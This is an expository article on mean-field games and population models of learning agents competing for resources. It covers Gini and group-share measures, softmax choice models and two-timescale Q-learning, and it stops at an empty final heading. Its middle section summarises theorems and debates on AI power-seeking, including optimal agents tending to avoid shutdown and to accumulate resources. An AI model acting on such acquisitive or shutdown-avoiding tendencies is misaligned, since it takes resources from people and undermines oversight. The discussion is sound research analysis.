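# Mean-field and large-population models of learning agents competing for resources

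## Mean-field models and how concentration is measured

A mean-field model describes mathematically a very large population of interacting agents, in which each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population rather than to each other agent individually. The agents may be households, traders, drivers or computer programs. The name comes from physics, which uses the same simplification for systems with huge numbers of particles. When the agents choose how to pursue their own objectives, the model is a mean-field game. The study of these games is a branch of game theory that dates from the mid-2000s.

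In many such games, agents compete for a scarce resource. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause harm, ask who ends up with it when every agent has a slight acquisitive bias, meaning a tendency to gain or keep more resources than its assigned task requires. This matters to them because developers run many copies of the same system at once, so a mild bias in one copy is present in all of them, and the copies together might accumulate resources that no single copy would.

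### From pairs to a distribution

In a simple example, a thousand agents draw on one pool of computing time. Each agent's holding sits at one of ten levels, and in each period the agent decides whether to draw more. A crowded pool yields less, so what one agent gets depends on what the others do. The population contains 499,500 pairs of agents, and a list of every agent's level can take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different values. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) sets out the general form of the game, in which an agent's policy (the rule that determines its action in each state) takes that entire list as input. Nobody can compute or store such a rule for a thousand agents.

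But most of the list is irrelevant. If the pool is slow because 300 agents are drawing on it, it doesn't matter which 300. An agent's prospects depend on the others' holdings only through ten fractions, the proportion of agents at each level. The list can be replaced with these fractions when the game has two properties, which Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) call symmetry and anonymity in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* Symmetry means that every player faces the same rules, and anonymity means that swapping any two of the other players doesn't change an agent's situation.

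Size helps in two further ways. When one agent in a thousand starts to draw, the fraction of agents drawing moves by 0.001, so the agent can treat that fraction as given. Chance also largely cancels out. If each of the thousand agents draws with probability 0.3, independently of the rest, the fraction that actually draws has a standard deviation of about 0.0145; with 100,000 agents it is about 0.0015. In the limit of infinitely many agents the distribution follows a fixed path that every agent can foresee. (This holds for independent chance. Common noise, a shock that hits all agents at once, does not average out.)

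The distribution that remains is the mean field. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning in Mean Field Games* that this simplifies the model by replacing all the interactions among individuals with a single interaction between a representative player and the mean field.

### The two-step loop

A mean-field game is a game among so many agents that no single agent can shift the mean field, which is the distribution of the population. Its solution is easiest to understand as a loop that starts with a guess at this distribution in every period. The first step is to find the policy that is best for one agent if the guess is right. This is an ordinary single-agent decision problem because the agent cannot shift the distribution. The second step is to work out the distribution that results when every agent follows that policy. If the result matches the guess, the policy and the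 distribution together form a mean-field equilibrium. If it does not, the policy is a best response to a distribution that the agents do not produce.

In the discrete-time version of Guo and Laurière, s stands for an agent's state (here, its holding), a for its action, and t for the period, from 0 to T. The mean field νₜ(s, a) is the fraction of agents that are in state s and take action a in period t. An agent receives the reward rₜ(s, a, νₜ) and moves to a new state s′ with probability Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ). A policy π gives the probability πₜ(a | s) of each action in each state. Against a given mean field ν, the policy earns in expectation

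J(π; ν) = E[ Σₜ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ, νₜ) ].

The first step of the loop picks a policy π that maximises J(π; ν) while ν stays fixed. For the second step, let μₜ(s) be the fraction of agents in state s. When everyone uses π, this fraction evolves as

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ), with νₜ(s, a) = μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s).

An equilibrium is a pair (π, ν) in which π is optimal against ν and ν is the mean field that π generates. With finitely many states, actions and periods, at least one equilibrium exists if rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the mean field, but uniqueness requires stronger assumptions.

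A one-period game, adapted from a congestion example of theirs, illustrates the loop. Each agent either draws one unit from the pool or abstains. Drawing is worth g − λx, where g is the value of the unit for the agent's task, x is the fraction of agents that draw, and λ is the strength of crowding. Abstaining is worth nothing. Suppose that g is smaller than λ. If the agents expect x to be below g/λ, they all draw and x is 1; if they expect it to be above g/λ, none of them draws and x is 0. Their expectation is correct only if it is x = g/λ. Drawing and abstaining are then equally good, so an agent loses nothing by drawing with probability g/λ, and when all agents do this, the fraction that draws is g/λ. With g = 0.3 and λ = 1, 30% of the agents draw.

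If every agent also has a small bias b, an extra value it places on drawing that is unrelated to its task, the equilibrium fraction becomes (g + b)/λ, up to a maximum of 1. A bias of 0.05 raises the fraction from 30% to 35%. Crowding limits this increase, so the effect of a bias depends on its size relative to λ. If crowding is ten times weaker (λ = 0.1) and the unit is worth ten times less (g = 0.03), the unbiased population still draws at a rate of 30%, but the same bias of 0.05 raises the rate to 80%.

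Equilibrium is a condition of consistency, and it does not guarantee that learning agents will reach it. In the example, a population that starts from the guess x = 0.2 and mechanically follows the loop jumps to 1, then to 0, then back to 1, and never settles. The condition can also allow more than one outcome. Suppose an agent that draws loses g but gains λx, which grows as more agents draw, so that drawing is worth λx − g. Then "nobody draws" and "everybody draws" are both equilibria, and the definition gives no reason to expect one over the other.

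An equilibrium need not be good for the agents, either. In the unbiased pool game with g = 0.3 and λ = 1, crowding cancels the entire value of drawing, and the average payoff is zero. A planner who could set one policy for all agents would have 15% of them draw, for an average payoff of 0.0225. This cooperative problem is called mean-field control, and Laurière and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of the game. The planner accounts for how a change of policy changes the mean field, which no single agent has reason to do. With the bias, 35% of the agents draw, which is further from the planner's choice, and the average payoff, counted in task value alone, is −0.0175.

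Two groups arrived at the loop independently. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), working in control engineering, looked in *Large population stochastic dynamic games* for individual controls that are each optimal against what they call the mass effect and that together produce that same mass effect. They named this principle Nash certainty equivalence. The mathematicians Lasry and Lions (2007) gave the subject its usual name in *Mean field games*, a survey built on three examples from economics and finance. Both groups drew the analogy with statistical physics. Related ideas appeared earlier in economics, where Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal studied dynamic games with a continuum of anonymous players in 1988. Carmona (2020) points out in *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* that much of macroeconomics also follows the same two steps without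 the vocabulary of games. Economists take aggregate quantities such as prices as given, let each participant optimise, and then check that the participants' choices are compatible with those aggregates.

### What carries over to a finite population

No real population is infinite, so the usefulness of a mean-field equilibrium depends on how well it describes a game of N agents. The standard result is that the equilibrium policy is nearly optimal in such a game. A set of policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. Guo and Laurière prove that if all N agents adopt the mean-field equilibrium policy, they form an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε > 0, provided that N is large enough. Their version of the result requires that rewards vary continuously with the mean field and that an agent's transitions not depend on the mean field. It also covers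 only deviations to policies that respond to time and the agent's own state, which excludes an agent that watches particular rivals and reacts to them.

Yardim and colleagues work out how large N has to be. They allow transitions to depend on the mean field but require rewards and transitions to be Lipschitz, which means that a small change in the mean field never alters them by more than a fixed multiple of that change. The argument runs in three stages:

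- The actual distribution of N agents strays from the mean field by an amount of order 1/√N, because it is an average over N partly random individuals. Each period of play can multiply the gap by a factor L, which depends on the dynamics.
- Since rewards are Lipschitz, an agent that follows the equilibrium policy earns nearly what the mean-field calculation predicts, and so does an agent that deviates.
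- In the mean-field calculation no deviation pays. In the finite game, then, a deviation can pay only by as much as the two predictions are off.

For a game of H periods with L = 1, the possible gain is at most of order H³/√N, so halving the bound on this error takes four times as many agents. With ten periods, and ignoring the constant factor, the bound drops below one period's maximum reward only when there are more than a million agents. If L is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with H, and in some games the actual error does too.

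The rate 1/√N is typical but not universal. *Linear Quadratic Extended Mean Field Games and Control Problems* (2023) gives this rate for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) gives it for games with discrete states, actions and time. The rate proven in *Discrete-time mean field games with risk averse-agents* (2020) is slower and worsens as the dimension d of the problem grows. At d = 3 it is N to the power −1/6, so halving the error takes 64 times as many agents.

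These are upper bounds, and the error in a particular game can be much smaller. Suppose a thousand agents play the pool game with g = 0.3 and λ = 1, each drawing with probability 0.3. An agent that draws adds to the crowding itself, so drawing is worth −0.0007 on average instead of zero. The agent's best deviation is never to draw, which gains it about 0.0002. The error here shrinks like 1/N because the payoff is linear in x and the random fluctuations of x cancel in expectation. Carmona discusses a richer case that also has an exact solution for every N, a stylised model in which banks lend to and borrow from one another. Each bank adjusts its reserves in proportion to their distance from the average. The number of banks enters the solution only through terms such as 1 − 1/N, so its effect disappears as N grows.

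### Concentration and group share

Once a model yields a distribution of holdings, the next task is to summarise how unequal it is. The Gini coefficient does so with a single number. It is the average absolute difference between the holdings of two agents picked at random, divided by twice the average holding:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m),

where n is the number of agents, xᵢ is the holding of agent i, and m is the average holding. The coefficient is 0 when all agents hold the same amount. When one agent holds everything it is 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 in a large population.

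Suppose that ten agents hold 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30 units, 100 in total. Two agents picked at random (possibly the same agent twice) differ by 8.56 units on average. The Gini coefficient is this difference divided by twice the average holding, or 8.56/20 = 0.428. A more direct measure is a top share, the fraction of the total that the richest agents hold. Here the top 10%, a single agent, holds 30% of the units, and the top 20% holds half.

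The two measures can disagree. If one agent holds 52.8 units and the other nine hold about 5.24 each, the Gini coefficient is again 0.428, but the top agent's share rises from 30% to nearly 53%. The Gini coefficient reflects differences across the whole distribution, including those among the poor, whereas a top share measures only what the richest agents hold. The top share is usually more informative when the concern is a dominant agent.

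Both measures describe the distribution at a single moment. Laurière and colleagues distinguish games in which the mean field evolves from stationary games, in which it stays constant while individual agents keep changing state. In a stationary population, the Gini coefficient stays the same whether one agent is rich forever or a different agent is rich every week. Very large populations raise a further difficulty because the mean field consists of fractions of agents. One agent in a thousand counts for a thousandth of it, even if that agent holds half the pool. Models with a fixed ceiling on holdings, such as those with finitely many states, rule out such a large individual share by construction.

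Concentration in this sense describes how resources are divided among the agents, but not how much the agents hold together compared with everyone else. The group share measures this as the fraction of all resources that a group of agents holds, however the group divides them. Suppose the ten agents hold 100 of the world's 1,000 units and outsiders hold the other 900.

| | Gini coefficient among the ten | Top agent's share of the ten's holdings | Group share |
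|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.43 | 30% | 10% |
| Every agent doubles its holding at the outsiders' expense | 0.43 | 30% | 20% |
| One agent takes everything from the other nine | 0.90 | 100% | 10% |

If all ten double their holdings, the ratios among them stay the same, so no measure of concentration within the group changes, even though the outsiders lose 100 units. Concentration reaches its maximum when one member takes everything the other nine hold, but this takes nothing from the outsiders.

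The two can even move in opposite directions. In the pool game, a bias of 0.05 raises what agents draw from the pool from 0.30 to 0.35 units per agent. Within a single period, the fraction x of agents hold one unit each and the rest hold none, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − x, which falls from 0.70 to 0.65. The agents take more from the pool but share it more evenly, so someone who watched only for a dominant agent would see this as an improvement.

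### Forms of acquisitive bias

A slight bias can enter a model in several places, and the place affects what the bias does:

- A taste for holding resources adds a term to the agent's reward, like b in the pool game.
- More patience changes the discount factor, the weight that an agent puts on the next period relative to the present one. At a factor of 0.96 a unit that arrives in 50 periods is worth 0.13 today; at 0.95 it is worth 0.077. A difference of one percentage point has become one of about 70%, and the more patient agent has that much more reason to save.
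- Better odds change the transition probabilities. An agent that wins 51% of its one-unit trades can expect to be 20 units ahead after a thousand of them, although luck alone typically moves the total by about 32 units in either direction.
- Lower costs let an agent keep acquiring at a point where its rivals would stop because the next unit no longer pays.
- A wish to beat others makes the reward depend on the agent's holding relative to the average. The agent then has a reason to acquire more whenever the others do, even if it has no use for the resource.

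An agent could have better odds or lower costs without being biased in the ordinary sense, since these are advantages rather than inclinations. They belong on the list because many models of accumulation have no parameter for what an agent wants, and an advantage is the nearest substitute in those models.

It also matters how many agents have the bias. The whole population can share a taste for holding or a high degree of patience, but not better odds if one agent's gain is another's loss, because when everybody gets slightly better at winning, their odds return to 50%. The basic mean-field game gives all agents the same rewards and transition probabilities, so it suits the study of a uniform bias. A modeller needs at least two types of agent, each with its own distribution, to find out what a biased minority takes from an unbiased majority. Guo and Laurière list such multi-population games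 among the extensions of the basic theory.

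## Noisy agents with a small taste for acquiring

The pool game assumed, without explanation, that agents place an extra value b on drawing. One possible explanation is that resources help with almost any goal, so an agent might seek them even if nobody gave it a taste for them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and AI safety researchers have tried to prove versions of it. Their theorems suggest why b might be above zero, but they mostly concern one agent at a time, so predicting how a large population with a small b behaves requires a separate model.

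### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies a single agent in a Markov decision process. The agent moves among finitely many states, and its action in each state sets the probabilities of the next state. The environment is fixed, but the reward function is left open. The paper assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy for whatever reward function it has, and examines which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

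"Most" is defined here by counting the ways to reassign a reward function's rewards to the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, it is better in at least as many of these reassignments as it is worse. For example, an agent can leave the pool, which ends the game, or draw a unit and put it to one of two uses. The three outcomes carry rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Leaving is best in two of the six possible orders, and drawing is best in the other four.

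The theorem generalises this count. If the options that remain after drawing include a relabelled copy of those that remain after leaving, and a further condition keeps the two sets separate, then drawing tends to be optimal at any discount factor. The proof pairs every reward function that favours leaving with one that favours drawing, by exchanging the rewards of matching states. A related result shows that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid any particular state that they cannot leave. Being shut down is usually such a state.

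Turner and colleagues also define a measure of power, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ],

where γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward in the current state s, and V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s onwards. The average E runs over a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

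Optimal actions do not always lead to more POWER. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives a counterexample in which an action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 rather than 2/3 but is optimal with a probability of only one third. The paper has no theorem about taking resources from others, only a conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. It leaves open when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

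Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. Roughly, a decision rule is retargetable from leaving to drawing if every goal that makes it favour leaving can be rearranged into one that makes it favour drawing. If each such goal has n distinct rearrangements that do this, then at least n times as many goals favour drawing as favour leaving. In the example, n is 2.

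Retargetable decision rules include accepting any outcome above a threshold, choosing at random, minimising utility, and softmax choice, a noisy rule in which better options are more likely but not certain. A rule that always leaves, whatever its goal, is not retargetable, and neither is a learning algorithm too weak to find the alternatives. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, does not get out of the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its reward cannot steer it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect the tendency to strengthen as training methods improve, but they call this speculation.

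For very noisy agents, the result depends heavily on how the modeller counts outcomes. An agent that picks each of the three outcomes with equal probability draws two times out of three, but only because the example has two uses for a unit and one way of leaving. If the modeller split "leave" into five equivalent outcomes, the same agent would leave more often than it draws.

### Objections, and the step to several agents

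Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on a similar point about counting. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can roam but never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would enter, engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if agents would see that Dreamland is much like being shut down and stay out, the number of states is not a good guide to what they do.

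He also questions what rearranged goals reveal about an actual agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two values were swapped. This doesn't make that person likely to rob her, or lucky to have their actual values, because their upbringing didn't assign those values by shuffling. Training doesn't assign an AI system's goals by shuffling either.

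Thorstad mainly criticizes the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity. That argument requires agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and he points out that a tendency to avoid shutdown falls well short of this. The gap matters less for a slight bias, which is a far weaker assumption, but his objection about rearranged goals still applies. The theorems count reward functions. They don't give a value for b or the probability that training makes it positive, so b has to be measured.

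Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utility function is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one position gives the agent a wider range in every direction than another, the agent almost surely chooses it. An all-purpose resource such as money or computing power might widen the range in this way, although Tarsney says this assumption is quite idealised.

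Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and he proves that no measure of power can rank all of these choices in a way that predicts what such agents choose. A case with three outcomes shows why. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to 60%, which leaves the others at 20% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it always avoids that outcome instead of avoiding it 80% of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where it gets that outcome 60% of the time instead of 50%.

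Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, and relatively little when many agents compete and none can hope for such power. A large population sharing a pool of resources is much closer to the second situation. He also leaves open the question of when gaining power means taking it from others.

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Jacob Stavrianos proposes a definition of POWER for games with several players. A player's POWER is the best expected reward it could get, averaged over its possible goals, while the other players' strategies stay fixed. He proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their combined POWER is at least that total. It equals the total exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

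For instance, Ann and Bob compete for one unit by each choosing a left or right door. Ann gets the unit if they choose the same door, and Bob gets it otherwise. If both always choose left, Ann wins, but Bob could have won by switching. Each has a POWER of 1, so the sum is 2 although only one unit exists. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than half a unit, and the sum falls to 1. Stavrianos takes this to mean that power becomes scarcer as agents become more competent. One commenter found the result fairly obvious, since better play by one side always limits what the other can get. The sum is also a poor guide to how the unit is divided, because it would be 1 at any equilibrium, however unequal the shares.

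None of this amounts to a theorem about a large population of weak optimisers. Nobody appears to have published one, although the literature is scattered enough that one could have gone unnoticed.

### A population that chooses by softmax

*Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, a 1995 working paper by Brock and Durlauf, presents a simple economic model of people who choose between two options and want to conform to what others choose. For these agents, the options are to acquire a unit (s = +1) or leave it (s = −1). The average choice m lies between −1 and 1, and a fraction (1 + m)/2 of the agents acquire.

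An agent that expects the average choice to be m values option s at s(b + Jm). Its task gives it no reason to prefer either option, so b is purely a bias toward acquiring. If the interaction strength J is negative, acquiring becomes less attractive as more agents do it, as in a crowded pool. If J is positive, acquiring becomes more attractive, perhaps because agents fear that nothing will be left. Brock and Durlauf study positive J, but the equation also works for negative J.

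Under softmax choice, the agent acquires with probability

P = e^{B(b + Jm)} / (e^{B(b + Jm)} + e^{−B(b + Jm)}).

The inverse temperature B measures how strongly the agent optimises. At B = 0 it chooses at random, and when B is large it almost always picks the better option. *Collective behaviours in the stock market* (2014) derives the same rule from agents that always pick what seems best, but whose payoffs include a private random term. The noise can therefore stand for mistakes or differences between agents that the modeller can't see.

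The agent's average choice is P − (1 − P), which simplifies to tanh(B(b + Jm)). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is close to a straight line with slope 1 near zero. In equilibrium the average that agents expect is the average that they produce:

m = tanh(B(b + Jm)).

This single equation expresses the two-step loop of a mean-field game, except that the agents respond noisily instead of optimally. *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* points out that the same equation describes a magnet in the Curie–Weiss model.

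When b and m are small, tanh(z) is roughly z, so the equation becomes m ≈ Bb + BJm. Solving for m gives

m ≈ Bb / (1 − BJ).

Without interaction, the bias moves the average choice by Bb. Interaction multiplies this shift by 1/(1 − BJ). When BJ is between 0 and 1, the multiplier comes from feedback. The initial shift Bb makes acquiring more attractive, which adds a shift of BJ times Bb, which in turn adds (BJ)² times Bb, and so on. Negative J makes the multiplier less than 1. As BJ approaches 1, the formula grows without limit, but m is then no longer small, so the full equation is needed.

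The table gives solutions of the full equation for b = 0.01 and B = 1.

| Interaction strength J | Average choice m | Share of agents that acquire |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (crowding) | 0.005 | 50.25% |
| 0 (no interaction) | 0.010 | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.097 | 54.8% |
| 1 | 0.305 | 65% |
| 1.2, upper state | 0.68 | 84% |
| 1.2, lower state | −0.64 | 18% |

The agents have the same tiny bias in every row. Crowding halves its effect, and an interaction strength of 0.9 multiplies it almost tenfold.

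When BJ is below 1, an unbiased population has only one equilibrium, with half the agents acquiring. Above this critical value, it has two stable states, one in which most agents acquire and one in which most leave. Brock and Durlauf prove that several equilibria exist once social interactions exceed a threshold. A bias toward acquiring favours the state in which most acquire, and slightly raises the value of BJ at which the other state appears. With b = 0.01 and B = 1, the state in which most leave exists only when J is above about 1.06.

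Past this point, the bias has little influence on how many agents acquire in each state. At J = 1.2, an unbiased population has stable states at m = 0.66 and m = −0.66, close to those in the table. But the bias can decide which state the population reaches. If agents start out evenly split and adjust gradually, a bias of 0.01 is enough to send them to the upper state. An unstable equilibrium at m = −0.05 separates the two states, so a population moves to the upper state if more than about 47.5% of its agents already acquire, and to the lower state, despite its bias, if fewer do.

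Stronger optimisation affects the two regimes differently. With J fixed at 0.9 and b at 0.01, raising B from 1 to 1.2 takes BJ past the critical value. In a population that starts evenly split, the share of agents that acquire then rises from 55% to 76%. With crowding, m can never exceed b/|J|, however well the agents optimise. This limit, which is 0.01 for the same b and J = −1, corresponds to b/λ in the pool game, where agents optimised perfectly and only crowding limited the bias.

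Crowding limits the equilibrium response but can make the equilibrium harder to reach. If BJ is below about −1 and all agents react simultaneously to the last period's average, they keep overshooting, as in the pool game. They settle down if only a small fraction revise their choice each period.

### Why a small bias matters more in a large population

A bias of 0.01 is hard to detect in a single agent. With J = 0 and B = 1, the agent acquires 50.5% of the time. In a thousand choices, the expected number of acquisitions is 505, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the observed count could easily be below 500. The expected effect reaches twice the standard error after roughly 40,000 independent choices.

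The same arithmetic applies across a population. Each choice has mean m and standard deviation √(1 − m²), which is close to 1 when m is small. Add up the choices of N agents whose errors are independent, and the total (acquirers minus leavers) has mean Nm and standard deviation of about √N. The shared bias grows in proportion to N and the noise only with its square root. The bias is therefore larger than the noise once

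N > (noise/bias)² ≈ (1/m)².

At m = 0.01, the expected surplus of acquirers equals its standard deviation when there are 10,000 agents. With 100 agents, the expected surplus is 1 and the standard deviation is 10, so chance decides the result. With a million agents, the expected surplus is 10,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000, so acquirers are practically certain to be in the majority.

Interaction shifts the threshold to about 40,000 agents when J = −1 and to slightly more than 100 when J = 0.9. The lower figure assumes that agents respond to the average they expect, so that one agent's error does not affect the others. If they respond to the average they observe, the feedback that amplifies the bias also amplifies chance fluctuations, and the threshold is closer to 1,000.

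This argument holds only if the agents' errors are independent. Copies of one AI system may make the same mistake on the same input, which is a form of common noise.

### What the model leaves out

The softmax model predicts how many agents acquire but not who ends up with what. All agents have the same b, B and J, and an agent's holdings don't affect its next choice. Suppose the agents repeat the choice for a thousand periods, with independent errors, and each agent that chooses to acquire in a period gets one unit. Without interaction, almost every agent collects between 450 and 560 units, so holdings are nearly equal. In the upper state at J = 1.2, a typical agent collects about 840, and holdings are even more equal. If the extra units come from outsiders, the group's share rises by about two thirds while concentration among the agents falls.

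The model assumes equality, so it provides no evidence that biased agents share evenly. Concentration can build up only if something persists from one period to the next, such as an advantage that grows with wealth or a lasting difference between agents.

The prediction also depends heavily on J, which is hard to guess. If J is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the response to a bias of 0.01 drops from 0.097 to about 0.05. The average choice alone is not enough to infer J, because m = 0.097 fits both J = 0.9 with a bias of 0.01 and J = 0 with a bias nearly ten times larger. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by varying what agents are told about how many others acquire and recording how their choices change. The bias also needs to be measured, which experiments with language models have begun to do.

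A single J may be too simple, because agents might rush to acquire a resource while it is plentiful and lose interest once it becomes congested. J would then change sign. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) concedes that a uniform, fixed interaction might look like a crude approximation, but recommends testing it against data before moving to models in which the interaction differs from pair to pair.

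## Reinforcement learners in a capital-accumulation game

In an accumulation game, unlike in the softmax model, agents' holdings carry over from one period to the next and grow. Such a game also raises the question of how agents that do not know the equilibrium might find it, which the definition of equilibrium does not answer. Laurière and colleagues distinguish two meanings of learning. In game theory, players adjust to one another over many rounds, and theorists study whether their behavior settles. In machine learning, a program uses data to get better at a task. An algorithm can get better at its task without showing that the behavior of a population of players would settle.

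### Huang's game

Minyi Huang, one of the three engineers who formulated Nash certainty equivalence, introduced the game in *A Mean Field Capital Accumulation Game with HARA Utility* (2013). An agent begins period t with wealth Xₜ, invests an amount αₜ and consumes the rest. It cannot borrow, so αₜ lies between 0 and Xₜ. Its wealth in the next period is

Xₜ₊₁ = G(zₜ, Wₜ) αₜ,

where zₜ is the average investment of the whole population and Wₜ is a random shock, drawn independently for each agent. The return G falls as z rises. The agent maximises

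E[ Σₜ ρᵗ (Xₜ − αₜ)^γ / γ ],

with t running from 0 to T. Here ρ is the discount factor, and γ lies between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of consumption adds less than the one before.

Returns fall as total investment rises, but an agent that doubles its own investment still doubles its expected output, because it is too small to affect z. In a talk on the model, *Mean Field Consumption-Accumulation Optimization with HARA Utility* (2013), Huang describes this as a diminishing return for the sector rather than for the individual.

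If the agent takes the path of z as given, its best policy is to invest the same fraction of its wealth whether it is rich or poor:

αₜ = Xₜ / (1 + φ(zₜ) Dₜ₊₁), with φ(z) = (ρ E[G(z, W)^γ])^(−1/(1−γ)).

The recursion Dₜ = φ(zₜ)Dₜ₊₁ / (1 + φ(zₜ)Dₜ₊₁) gives the numbers D, working backwards from D_T = 1. In the last period the agent consumes everything. The second step of the loop computes the average investments that this policy produces. Huang proves that for some path of z, the loop returns the same path. He also proves that the resulting policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium in a large finite population, though without the usual rate of 1/√N, because he does not require G to be Lipschitz.

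Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics*, test a learning algorithm on a small version with T = 2. Starting wealth is uniform between 0 and 1, W is 0.9 with probability 0.75 and 1.3 otherwise, ρ is 0.95 and γ is 0.2. The return is G = g(z)W, with

g(z) = C / (ρ E[W^γ] (1 + (C − 1)z³)) and C = 3.

Solving Huang's equations for these values shows that agents invest about 72% of their wealth in the first period and 54% in the second. At the second decision, each unit that one agent invests returns 2.34 units on average. If all agents invest slightly more, the return drops for everyone, and total output rises by only 0.50 for each extra unit. A planner who chooses one policy for everybody takes this drop into account, and so has much less reason to invest than a competing agent, who responds to the return of 2.34.

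### Q-learning with two learning rates

Angiuli and colleagues do not give their learner G or the shock probabilities. It uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that builds a table of action values by trial and error. The entry Qₜ(x, a) estimates the total reward from investing a at wealth x in period t and choosing well afterwards. A second table, θₜ, estimates how investments are distributed across the population. Both tables cover wealth and investment from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.05.

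The learner plays the three periods over and over. Each run is an episode, and in each period of an episode:

1. The learner observes its wealth x. With probability 0.85 it makes the investment with the highest estimated value, and otherwise it tries a random one that it can afford.
2. It moves its estimate of the population towards the investment a that it just made: θₜ ← θₜ + η_θ(δₐ − θₜ), where δₐ is the distribution in which everyone invests a.
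3. A simulator computes the average investment from θₜ and returns a reward r and the next wealth x′.
4. The learner corrects the action value: Qₜ(x, a) ← Qₜ(x, a) + η_Q[r + ρ maxₐ′ Qₜ₊₁(x′, a′) − Qₜ(x, a)]. In the last period the bracket contains only r − Qₜ(x, a).

The model contains only one learner, which treats the record of its own behaviour as that of a population of identical agents.

The learning rates η_Q and η_θ both shrink over time, at speeds the experimenters choose. For the competitive solution, η_θ shrinks faster. After 10,000 episodes it is about 0.0004, while η_Q is about 0.015 for an entry the learner has visited 1,000 times. For the cooperative solution, η_θ is 0.63 and η_Q is 0.005 at the same point.

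When η_θ is much smaller than η_Q, the estimated population barely changes while the action values adjust to it. The learner therefore finds its best response to a nearly fixed population, which is the first step of the mean-field loop. The estimate then drifts towards the behaviour that this response produces, which is the second step. In the pool game, a learner that starts from an estimate of 20% drawing finds that drawing is worthwhile. As it draws, the estimate rises slowly until it passes 30%, where drawing stops being worthwhile. The estimate then stays close to 30% instead of jumping between 0 and 100%.

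When η_θ is much larger, the estimated crowd changes as soon as the learner's policy does, so the learner experiences the crowding that would result if everyone copied it. In the pool game, a policy of drawing at rate x earns x(0.3 − x), which is highest at the planner's 15%. The ratio of the two rates therefore determines whether the learner treats the crowd as fixed or as a consequence of its own policy.

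This explanation is heuristic, and a later convergence proof changed the cooperative version of the method. *Convergence of Multi-Scale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2023) found that the cooperative learner has to keep a separate population estimate for every pair of state and action. Valuing an investment as a planner would requires an estimate of the population that would result if everyone in the same state made that investment. The paper proves convergence for both versions, first for an idealised algorithm that updates all entries at once and then for one that learns from samples.

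Their proof relies on one learning rate becoming negligible relative to the other. An, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*, cover any fixed ratio between the two rates. They combine the errors in the action values and in the distribution into a single quantity and show how fast it shrinks. This requires, among other things, that the influence of an agent's starting state fades over time. Work on the cooperative problem has since become a separate field. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, develop this field from a planner's decision problem in which the state is the entire population distribution.

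### How close the learned policies came

Angiuli and colleagues compared the learned investments with a benchmark in each of the three periods, averaging over ten runs. Huang's equations supplied the competitive benchmark. No formula is known for the cooperative solution, so they trained a neural network to approximate it, and this benchmark therefore has its own error. They report that the algorithm learned an approximation of each solution under the corresponding learning rates, but they show the match only in plots and don't quantify the error. In their second application, in which traders sell off their holdings, accuracy worsened towards the end of the trading period.

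The test is also too coarse to reveal a slight acquisitive bias. Investments come in steps of 0.05, which is 5% of wealth for an agent that holds one unit. Exploration also distorts the outcome enough that it could easily hide a small bias. If 15% of choices are random, and these invest half the agent's wealth on average, the average share invested in the first period falls from 72% to about 69%.

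### Learning from averages

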